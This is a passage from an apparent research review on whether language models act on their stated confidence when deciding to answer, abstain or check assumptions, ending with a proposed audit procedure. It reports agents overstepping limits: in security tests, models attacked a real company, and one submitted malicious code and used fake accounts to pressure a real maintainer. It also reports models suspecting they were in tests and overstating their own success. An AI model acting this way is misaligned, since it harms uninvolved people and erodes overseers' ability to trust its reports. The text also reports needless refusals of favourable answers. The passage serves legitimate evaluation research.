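This is the earlier threshold for acting, loss ÷ (loss + gain), with a gain of 1 and a loss of λ.

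| Penalty λ | Confidence needed | Expected score with confidence 0.80 | Expected score with confidence 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.909 | −1.20 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.990 | −19.20 | −1.02 |

A model with a confidence of 0.98 should answer at penalties of 1 and 10 and abstain at 100.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts the same rule on another scale. A right answer earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, so the threshold is τ. The paper notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows how likely it is to be right. An overconfident model can follow the rule exactly and still lose many points.

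Following the rule doesn't prove that an override has occurred, because an agent that weighs the chance of error at every penalty can follow it too. An auditor also needs evidence from a low-stakes test, such as the inexpensive precaution, that the agent normally ignores the possibility of error.

### Ten models that went on answering

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test called RiskEval on ten models from 2025. It used three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is extremely hard; GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, which has school maths problems.

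Each model was told how many points it would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and abstaining, then asked for its best answer and its confidence. Only the penalty for a wrong answer changed between runs. It ranged from 0.1 to 100, which raised the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.09 to 0.99. The models had to work out that threshold themselves.

The models rarely abstained, and changing the penalty hardly affected how often they did. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is appropriate because a penalty is not evidence about the answer. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

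Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if software had applied the rule to its stated confidence. These are some of the results for penalties of 10 or more. Each score is the average number of points divided by 1 + λ, which keeps the largest penalties from outweighing the rest.

| Model | Questions | Average stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Score from own decisions | Score with the rule imposed |
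|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HLE | 0.847 | 0.726 | 0.619 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | HLE | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | HLE | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | HLE | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPQA | 0.859 | 0.089 | 0.160 | −0.181 | 0.007 |

At these penalties, imposing the rule improved the scores of all ten models on both HLE and GPQA. But on HLE, all ten still scored below 0, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. Much of the gain on HLE came from abstaining more often, so it is weak evidence that the stated confidence was informative.

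The rule can also lower a model's score slightly. GPT-5-nano got nearly all the GSM8K questions right but stated an average confidence of only 0.81. The rule therefore made it withhold correct answers, and its score, averaged over all penalties, fell from 0.434 to 0.425.

### Policy consistency

Policy consistency is the share of questions on which a model's decision matches the rule, given the confidence it stated:

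policy consistency = (decisions that match the rule) ÷ (all decisions)

The calculation uses the stated confidence, the penalty and the decision, but not the correct answer, so it doesn't depend on calibration. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 in every answer but is right only 40 per cent of the time. At a penalty of 10, it should answer whenever its confidence is at least 0.909. If it answers everything, its policy consistency is perfect, though it loses an average of 5.6 points per question. A model that states 0.6 every time and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but if it answers everything at the same penalty, its policy consistency is zero.

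The Behavioral Alignment Score, which *BAS* introduces, does depend on which answers are right. It combines the results that would follow from acting on a model's confidence at a range of risk thresholds. It is therefore better for judging whether a user can rely on the confidence figures, but worse for judging whether the model itself acts on them.

High policy consistency can be misleading, because a model that always answers can achieve it by stating very high confidence. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest policy consistency but one of the worst scores from its own decisions, while DeepSeek-V3.2 has the lowest policy consistency and scores better.

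Policy consistency also counts a near miss as a complete failure. At a penalty of 10, a model that answers with a confidence of 0.90 has an expected loss of only 0.1 points, but its decision still counts as inconsistent. Wang and colleagues therefore also report how far the confidence was from the threshold, counting consistent decisions as zero. On HLE at high penalties, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.059 on this measure. About 85 per cent of its decisions were inconsistent, so those decisions missed the threshold by about 0.07 on average. GPT-5-nano's inconsistent decisions missed by about 0.46. Rounding or small arithmetic errors might explain GPT-4.1-mini's misses, but not GPT-5-nano's.

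Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but fail to act on it. Their results on HLE don't fully support this, because the models were poorly calibrated on it. The ECE of the ten models ranged from about 0.47 to 0.85, and GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 0.91 while getting only about 7 per cent of its answers right. GPT-5-mini's results on GPQA support the conclusion much better. The model was fairly well calibrated there, but at high penalties its decisions followed from its stated confidence only 16 per cent of the time.

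### Weighing costs without a question to answer

To follow the rule, a model has to answer the question, estimate its confidence and compare the expected scores. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which step goes wrong. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four-option multiple-choice questions and told them the points for each outcome.

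In the most extreme condition, a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models refused only 6 to 42 per cent of the GPQA questions. Wu and colleagues then replaced the questions with a pure gamble that had four choices and the same scoring. The models refused this 93 to 99 per cent of the time, so they could weigh the penalty well enough when there was no question to answer.

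The models also made the opposite mistake of refusing too often. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, they still refused some questions, although guessing at random would have earned 1.25 points on average. They refused some even when a wrong answer carried no penalty. An auditor who tests only high penalties would miss this error and might mistake excessive caution for good judgement.

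Wu and colleagues print one output where a model was 95 per cent confident and faced a penalty of 8 for a wrong answer. It refused to answer on the grounds that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although the expected score for answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55. The refusal resembles an override triggered by how alarming the loss looks rather than by the expected loss.

Giving each of the task's three steps its own prompt improved scores at high penalties. With a penalty of 8, the average score on GPQA rose from −3.47 to −1.31, where a perfect score is 1. Listing the three steps in a single prompt didn't help consistently. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also improved with separate prompts, from −1.41 to −0.23. At low penalties, separate prompts slightly lowered the average score, because the models still declined to answer questions on which even a random guess would gain points on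 average.

### Contracts that a model can decline

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models decided more rationally on a different task. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python code. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and ran 512 such series.

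Before deciding whether to accept a contract, each model stated how likely it was to succeed. All the models were overconfident, but their decisions mostly depended on whether the stated probability was above a threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it had mainly become more cautious. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at about the same rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

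Different instructions may partly explain the contrast with RiskEval. Barkan and colleagues told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing, while Wang and colleagues asked for a best answer. The models in the contract experiment also stated a probability and a decision on the same line, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about overriding the default. Barkan and colleagues chose each threshold to best fit the model's decisions, and a very low threshold perfectly fits a model that accepts everything. They also kept the possible loss at $1. The experiment shows that decisions can depend on stated confidence, but not that a model becomes more careful when the possible loss rises.

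In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models for their chance of success after every step of a long programming task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The confidence of an agent like that could pass the threshold for a risky action just because the agent has been working for a while.

### Stating the penalty or the threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, proposed that benchmarks state how confident a model needs to be before answering. Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains. The paper pairs a confidence threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, but its scoring rule requires 3. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026),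 gives the correct penalty.

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, on 4,326 short factual questions. They told the models how much credit abstaining would earn, using thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. Unlike the models in RiskEval, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The models responded to the penalties, but not enough to make up for overestimating how often they were right.

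Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models the threshold directly. They told models to choose an answer, privately rate its chance of being right, and abstain by asking a more knowledgeable model for advice if that chance was below T per cent. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and its confidence, measured earlier without an option to abstain, predicted its decisions about as strongly as T did. But it was too cautious, since at 80 per cent confidence it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when T was only 46.

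By shifting the activations of Gemma 3 27B to change its confidence, they could also make it abstain on 66.5 per cent of questions or on only 7.0 per cent. Most of the effect came through a change in the model's confidence in the available answers. So in at least one model, confidence helps determine whether it answers, even though stated confidence seemed to have little influence in RiskEval.

Gemma's response to the threshold depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80 per cent of questions at a threshold of 100 per cent. If they had tested only one prompt, they could easily have concluded that the model ignores thresholds.

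Kumaran and colleagues also found that token probabilities measured while the threshold was in the prompt already reflected the decision to answer or abstain. An auditor who uses token probabilities should therefore measure confidence before mentioning any cost.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

A model can abstain often without responding to the cost of error. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with the wording that Kalai and colleagues use. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20 per cent of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain", the average rose to 91 per cent. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points.

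Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points when the threshold rose, although it should have risen. Moon also checked individual questions. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one unless its confidence has changed. On average, the models' decisions broke this rule on 13.5 per cent of questions.

In a further test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. When these two had to judge their own answers without being told the probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

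These models are small, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest ones. The same method can still show whether any model responds to the stakes of an error or only to the option of not answering.

### Why a model might fail to abstain

On the reasoning disposition account, a model that keeps answering at a high penalty might believe its answer and rely on it because nothing overrides the default to do so. But many of the answers in RiskEval were probably not beliefs. GPT-5-nano's average confidence on HLE was about 0.5, and someone who gives an answer an even chance of being right is guessing, so there is no default for the penalty to override. Evidence of a penalty failing to override the default would have to come from answers the model is nearly sure of, such as one with a stated confidence of 0.97 at a penalty of 100. Averages over all questions don't separate these answers from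 the guesses.

A habit of answering explains the low-confidence answers better. Developers train assistants to be helpful and compare them on benchmarks that reward guessing. RiskEval's request for a "best answer" would strengthen this habit. Moon's results show how much one line about the form of the reply can weaken it.

Training can also produce a habit of abstaining. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with different penalties for error. The model abstained on 1 to 3 per cent of new problems at a quarter of the break-even penalty, and on at least 99 per cent at four times the break-even penalty, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Moon trained a model to abstain at certain thresholds, but it went back to answering over 90 per cent of questions when asked to reply in a few words.

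Perhaps the models don't treat losing points as a real loss, since a language model has no use for points. A person playing a quiz for nothing might ignore them too. But the models that Wu and colleagues tested refused almost every bad gamble, even though those gambles were also only for points. So those models don't disregard points in general, though they might still do so when they have a question to answer.

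Researchers can describe a more serious consequence of error, but the wording should not give the model other reasons to abstain. One prompt in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) warns that the user will be imprisoned and fined if the model makes mistakes. It also tells the model several times to be careful and to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. If a model abstained more with this prompt, researchers could not tell whether the harm, the urgent tone or the instructions were responsible.

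All these explanations predict that abstention will stay flat as the penalty rises, so the auditor has to change something else:

| Possible explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a habit of answering | Name abstaining as a permitted reply at every penalty, including zero | Abstention jumps by about the same amount at every penalty |
| It gives points no weight | Replace points with realistic losses in the same ratio, described just as plainly | Abstention follows the realistic losses but not the points |
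| It can't work out the threshold | State the threshold | Decisions follow the threshold |
| It takes its answer for granted, and the cost doesn't override this | Keep the penalty high and mention that the answer could be wrong | The model abstains after the reminder, with its confidence unchanged |

A model may treat the reminder as evidence that the answer is wrong, so the auditor has to check the model's confidence with and without it.

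In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models the payoffs, asked them to state their confidence, and gave them guidance on how to behave. According to Moon, they found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a larger penalty for error. The reward may counteract a habit of answering, the models may give gains more weight than losses, or both.

Training could change these results. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that teaches models to adjust when they abstain according to a threshold in the prompt. An earlier method had failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds. A model trained this way might follow stated thresholds closely but still miss an error cost that a task only implies.

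### Why decisions about outside events go better

In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the instructed thresholds when it made decisions about patients, players in a game and study results. The simplest explanation is that it is stronger than any model in the abstention experiments, since weaker models did worse on Smolin and Wilder's tasks too. Differences between the tasks probably also matter.

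One difference is that Smolin and Wilder's thresholds, which ranged from 5 to 33 per cent, were easier to follow. Penalties from 10 to 100 require a confidence of 91 to 99 per cent, and models often state round figures such as 90 or 95 per cent, which are too coarse for that range.

A model that recommends against screening a patient has still done what the user asked, but a model that abstains on a quiz question may seem to have failed at the task. Kumaran and colleagues reduced this problem by presenting abstention as a request for advice, which may be one reason their models abstained.

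A third difference is that a model taking a quiz has to estimate how likely its own answer is to be wrong. Barkan and colleagues found that models overestimate their chances of success, and a model that has just produced an answer may also be disposed to keep treating it as true. Moon found some evidence that the presence of an answer matters. The average score for following the rule rose from 0.037 to 0.182 when the test gave only a probability and a threshold, with no question or answer. Wu and colleagues' gambling result is consistent with this, although both studies used small or older models.

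A researcher could separate these possibilities by giving one model the same thresholds for its own answer, an answer attributed to a colleague, and an outside event, using cases where the model states equal confidence. If the model follows the thresholds for the colleague's answer but not for its own, the problem is how it treats its own work. If it follows them only for the outside event, the more likely cause is a tendency to avoid leaving questions unanswered.

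The backup agent's decision shares a feature with each kind of task. Whether the backup is complete is a fact about the outside world, so the agent needn't doubt its own answer. But nobody has told it that the backup is in question, whereas Smolin and Wilder's prompts present a patient's disease as uncertain. Good results on their tasks therefore don't guarantee that the agent will notice when its assumption has become dangerous.

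An auditor can test this by raising the possible loss from 20 units to 200, as in the earlier example, while keeping the backup log the same. As a control, the auditor can multiply both the loss and the saving by ten, since an agent that becomes more cautious then is reacting only to the size of the numbers. The task should also list the trial restore among the available commands at every level of loss. If it were listed only when the loss was higher, mentioning it could make the agent more cautious, as with Moon's "I abstain" line, and the auditor would wrongly attribute that caution to the higher loss.

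## How the default shows in agents that act over many steps

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* that when an agent acts over many steps, "one mistake can affect everything that follows". A model that gets a quiz question wrong loses points only on that question, but an agent that wrongly assumes a backup is complete may delete the old copy, report the space as free and schedule a migration, all based on that assumption.

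An agent that decides one step at a time can misjudge whether a check is worth the work. Suppose the agent's credence that the backup is complete is 0.98, and a trial restore takes 1 unit of work and would reveal any fault. A fault would lose 20 units at the deletion and another 40 at the migration. The restore therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units at the deletion and 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 at the migration. Neither alone justifies 1 unit of work, but together they come to 1.2, so the agent should run the restore before it starts. An agent that skips the restore may be taking the backup for granted, or it may be weighing the risk at each step without adding the risks together.

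During a long task, an agent can also keep an assumption but lose the evidence for it. When the record of the agent's work grows too long for the model to read, the model typically writes a summary and continues from that, which engineers call compaction. "The log shows no errors, so the backup is probably complete" can become "backup complete". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model's summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for people who were real.

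*SCOPER* (2026), which evaluates embodied agents such as robots, describes a rule for agents that can't settle a question. They may continue on a temporary assumption, but they may not record it as a verified fact or use it to mark a task as finished.

### The belief-action gap in a maze

Okcu and colleagues, whose agent walked into walls that it could correctly report, also tried to measure how well an agent's actions fit its beliefs. They ran gpt-oss-20b through their text maze 200 times, which gave 3,194 decisions. The maze is a 9 × 9 grid with 39 cells the agent can enter. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. At every step it sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but not its earlier moves.

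The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs by training probes for its position, the key and the door, and combining the readings into a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the maze. They estimated its preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the values that would best explain an agent's choices.

Let V(s, a) be the inferred value of the state that action a leads to from state s. Let E be the average over all the states the agent might be in, weighted by the probes' probabilities, and let c be the action the agent chose. The belief-action gap, R, and the value of perfect information, I, are then

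R = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, c)]

I = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)].

R is what the agent loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs. I is what it could gain by learning the true state before choosing. Their sum is the expected regret, the average amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best action in each possible state.

In a hypothetical example from Okcu and colleagues, moving right has an expected value of 2.47, and moving up, the best single move, has 3.95. An agent that learned the true state first could expect 5.34. If the agent moves right without learning the state, its expected regret is 2.87. This is the sum of R, the 1.48 it loses by not moving up, and I, the 1.39 it could gain over moving up by knowing the state. Perfect information would remove only the 1.39, because the rest comes from acting against the beliefs the agent already has.

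The same formula applies to the backup example. With a credence of 0.98, a gain of 1 and a possible loss of 20, deleting at once has an expected value of 0.58 and testing first has an expected value of zero, so R is zero for an agent that deletes at once. If the possible loss is 200, the expected value of deleting at once falls to −3.02, and R for the same agent rises to 3.02. An agent that keeps acting on a default it should have set aside would therefore show a large belief-action gap.

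Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with moves they forced from it before it had reasoned at all. These are the averages over all steps:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

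After reasoning, the gap between the agent's actions and its beliefs fell by 43 per cent, although the probes read the maze less accurately. In states they hadn't seen in training, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs sharper.

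There is some reason to doubt the size of the effect. In states left out of the fitting, the inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. Random guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the second set described the agent's preferences better. The probes also read only three tokens at each point. The agent could still look back at the grid, so a blurred reading at the end of its reasoning doesn't mean it had become less sure where it was.

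### When the agent settles on a move

For 1,276 of the decisions, Okcu and colleagues cut off the reasoning at many points and forced a move each time. They define the commitment point as the earliest cut after which the preferred move never changes. The median commitment point came 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the reasoning also contained an explicit conclusion, and the preferred move had almost always settled before that conclusion, by a median of 523 tokens. But the preferred move changed six times on average before the commitment point, which means that much of the earlier reasoning wasn't a justification for a choice already made.

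Few of these changes came from correcting a mistaken belief. In a smaller set of 46 decisions, the researchers also asked the model six questions at each point about the neighbouring walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. None of the questions was about which route to take, and someone who reads a map perfectly may still need several attempts to find the shortest route.

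To find out what controls the move, Okcu and colleagues put the reasoning from one decision after the prompt for another. The model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the actual prompt at most 0.165. Even adding a one-sentence claim that the model's second choice was correct usually changed its preference. The preference changed every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed it in 9.6 per cent of cases.

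Editing activations had much less effect. When the researchers shifted the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens in a direction associated with a particular move, the model chose that move 3.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as after a random shift. When they completely replaced those activations with ones from another decision, the model chose that decision's move 20.8 per cent of the time. Okcu and colleagues note that different edits might work better, and Kumaran and colleagues did change how often Gemma abstained when they shifted its activations.

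If other agents depend on their traces as much as this one did, the sentence "the backup is complete" can influence the next command even if the log doesn't support it. An auditor can test this without access to activations by deleting the sentence from a copy of the trace and checking whether the plan changes.

A test of one small model in one maze layout can show that beliefs, preferences and actions can be inconsistent with one another and can be measured separately, but not how often they are inconsistent in stronger models or in ordinary work. The maze also leaves out two things that matter for a default. The agent can't carry an assumption from one step to the next, because it starts afresh from a complete map each time, and it loses only a turn when it walks into a wall.

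### Acting without checking

Some of the clearest evidence that agents rely on unchecked assumptions comes from security tests that went wrong. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined cases in which its models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a fictional target. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with the target's name and recognised that it was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It almost never questioned or tested this assumption, and it attacked the company.

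When researchers replayed parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. This may be what a default looks like, since the model relied on the assumption without examining it and often dropped it when given contrary evidence. But because the clues were evidence that the assumption was false, the replays don't show that high stakes can override a belief. In the original runs, the model didn't check the assumption even though it risked harming a company it recognised as real.

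Another Anthropic model, which the company used only for research, did check whether the internet it had reached was real. It spent a long time testing this, but misread the results and decided that it was inside a replica. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on, so the company thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

Engineers can build the checking into the agent. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that holds back the code that would finish a task while the model lists up to five parts of the task that might be unfinished. The model must then look for evidence on each part without assuming that it is finished or unfinished.

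*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes agents that write their own rules for acting, together with the assumptions behind each rule and a check for each assumption. The system skips a rule once, within one episode, its assumption has failed at least three times and more often than it has held. The agent thus relies on each assumption by default until an exact condition is met. This condition suits a game in which the agent can recover from three failures, but not a deletion that nobody can undo. A more sensitive trigger would produce more false alarms, and the checks already raised a false alarm in 21 per cent of episodes of the video game Seaquest in which nothing had changed.

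An agent can also weigh the resources a check uses against the harm it might prevent. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) compares this approach, for facts an agent remembers from earlier work, with always going ahead and with checking whenever the budget allows. Its method can calculate the best policy exactly, but only for the premises on its list, which may be incomplete. This limit is serious because an agent is likely to leave out propositions it takes for granted.

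### Confidence that the task is done

When an agent stops, it also assumes that its work has succeeded. King and colleagues observe that agents often fail by stopping before they have confirmed that an action worked, rather than by doing the wrong thing. On the harder problems they selected from three benchmarks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 73.9 per cent of software repairs, 41.8 per cent of office workflows and 50.7 per cent of long tasks that call for special skills. According to earlier research they cite, agents state far too much confidence in their own success, which agrees with Barkan and colleagues' results on coding tasks.

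King and colleagues try to get a better figure by having a second model read the record of the finished task. The second model breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims and notes whether the evidence supports each one, undermines it or leaves it unverified. It then estimates a probability for each claim and multiplies them. For the backup agent, the claims might be that the old copy is gone (0.99), that the space is free (0.99) and that every customer record still exists somewhere (0.80). The product is 0.78, so the doubt about the unverified customer records lowers the overall estimate even though the other two claims are nearly certain.

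This method had a lower calibration error and Brier score on all three benchmarks than asking the second model how likely success was. One of the other methods seemed well calibrated but barely separated successes from failures, like the forecaster who gave every backup a probability of 0.7.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims are independent, which they are not if they rest on a shared assumption. Five independent claims with a probability of 0.95 each are all true with a probability of 0.77. If all five depend only on whether the backup is complete, they are true or false together, and the right figure is 0.95. Either figure is an outside estimate of how likely the work is to be right, so an auditor who wants to know how confident the agent itself was still has to ask it.

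### Replays of the July incident

In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's security tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At first the institute couldn't say how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

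Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked when left to continue, including in all 25 runs with all 16 edits. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

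Five other models also often attacked, even though they said when asked that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Perhaps Mythos 5 believed that everyone it dealt with was part of the test. It often wrote this in its reasoning, and the people in such exercises usually are invented. On the reasoning disposition account, it could have taken this for granted while working and considered the alternative only when a question raised it. That would explain both its answers and its actions. But a default that persists through 16 corrections isn't responding to evidence as a belief should.

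The institute's explanation is motivated reasoning. Its researchers found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model. It often cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach a conclusion partly because acting on it helps to finish the task. A premise that a system holds because it is useful is closer to what Bratman and Cohen call acceptance than to belief, except that nothing shows the model adopted the premise on purpose.

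The failure may instead have been one of values, with the model giving too little weight to harming someone. In Anthropic's study of a separate incident, Mythos 5 several times responded to signs that it was on the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. An agent that reasons like this would choose the same action whether or not it believed the internet was real, so its choice isn't evidence of which it believed. The institute also ran 100 other simulated scenarios, and when Mythos 5 held back from an attack in those, the reasons in its trace were mainly practical obstacles. However, Mythos 5 did stop in Anthropic's replays when it had unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, so whether it was real mattered at least somewhat to what the model did.

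Training in good conduct may also have affected the model's answers to direct questions more than its behaviour in long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues mention this possibility but can't test it without details of the training. It would explain why the model's answers and actions differ, but it wouldn't show what the model took to be true while it was acting.

The replays were simulations, and a model that noticed this might have behaved differently. This probably matters less for Mythos 5 than for newer models, because Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the 100 wider scenarios. Later Claude models attacked far less often in those scenarios but suspected a test much more often, so the institute can't tell how much of the improvement is real. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because that model was so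 often aware of being in a simulation.

None of these replays separates what the model believed from what it cared about, since the maintainer being real mattered mainly because the attack could harm him. Researchers could make this fact matter to the task too. In a closed simulation, they could tell the model that no machine in the exercise uses software from real outside projects, so attacking a real maintainer can't help it get the flag. A model that reasons from "this maintainer is real" would then drop the attack even if it didn't care about him. If the model drops the attack only in this version, the problem is its values. If it attacks in both versions while still answering that he is real, it isn't acting on that proposition.

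## An audit that scores belief and calibration separately

An auditor can combine these methods into one procedure that scores each of the four questions separately. The procedure is a design assembled from different studies, not an established standard, and none of those studies carried out all of its steps together. The auditor should do the following, in order:

1. Choose propositions that the agent relies on when nobody has mentioned them.
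2. Measure the agent's credence in each one, in a conversation separate from the task.
3. Vary the cost of an error and the price of a check, and keep the evidence the same.
4. Read the reasoning trace as supporting evidence.
5. Report separate scores for credence, calibration, use in reasoning and response to high costs.

### Choosing the propositions

The auditor starts with a record of the agent doing an ordinary job and lists what must be true for the job to succeed. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* does this systematically. It fixes the agent's action, runs it in a simulator with one premise made false at a time, and notes whether the outcome changes. If neither of two premises matters alone, it makes both false together. This catches cases like a database with two backups, where losing one does no harm but losing both does.

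This shows what the action depends on, but not what the agent takes into account, because the agent doesn't plan again. The auditor therefore also has to vary the evidence, as in the tests of reasoning. "The new backup is complete" is a good proposition to test if the deletion would lose data without a complete backup, a warning in the log changes the plan, and the agent's ordinary traces never question the proposition. Running the audit on a copy of the agent with a planted belief can help confirm that it can detect a default.

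### Measuring credence outside the task

Yamin and colleagues cite experiments in which asking people what they believed changed what they did next. The auditor should therefore ask for the probability only in copies of the agent's conversation, and let the original continue without the question.

The wording of a question about confidence also affects the figure a model gives. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the question, some with different scales and some with "certainty" or "confidence" in place of "probability". On its measure of stability, the models' figures scored 0.913 across these versions, compared with 0.986 when the researchers reworded only the prompt that asked for the answer.

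The tone of a prompt also affects the confidence that a model states. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that approval, criticism and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised stated confidence, while asking for confidence did not change the accuracy of the answers. The auditor should ask in a neutral tone, use several wordings and scales, and keep the whole range of answers as well as the average.

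### Three versions of the backup task

In the backup task, suppose that finishing the job earns 1 unit. If the agent deletes the old copy without a check and the backup is faulty, it loses L units. A trial restore costs c units and always reveals a fault. If it finds one, the agent leaves the old copy alone and ends with 0 − c. For an agent with a credence of p that the backup is complete, the expected values are

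not checking: p − (1 − p) × L

checking: p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × (0 − c) = p − c.

Checking is better when (1 − p) × L is greater than c, which means when p is below 1 − c/L. At a credence of 0.97, not checking is worth 0.97 − 0.03L and checking is worth 0.97 − c. The auditor runs three cells, which are versions of the task that differ only in L and c:

| Cell | L | c | Not checking | Checking | Check if credence is below |
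|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Cheap check | 1 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Costly error | 100 | 0.05 | −2.03 | 0.92 | 0.9995 |

An agent that weighs a 3 per cent risk skips the check in the ordinary cell but runs it in the other two, where checking takes little effort or an error would do serious harm. An agent that takes the backup for granted skips the check even when checking takes little effort. If the danger overrides its default, this agent runs the check when an error would do serious harm.

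| Ordinary | Cheap check | Costly error | What the pattern suggests at a credence of 0.97 |
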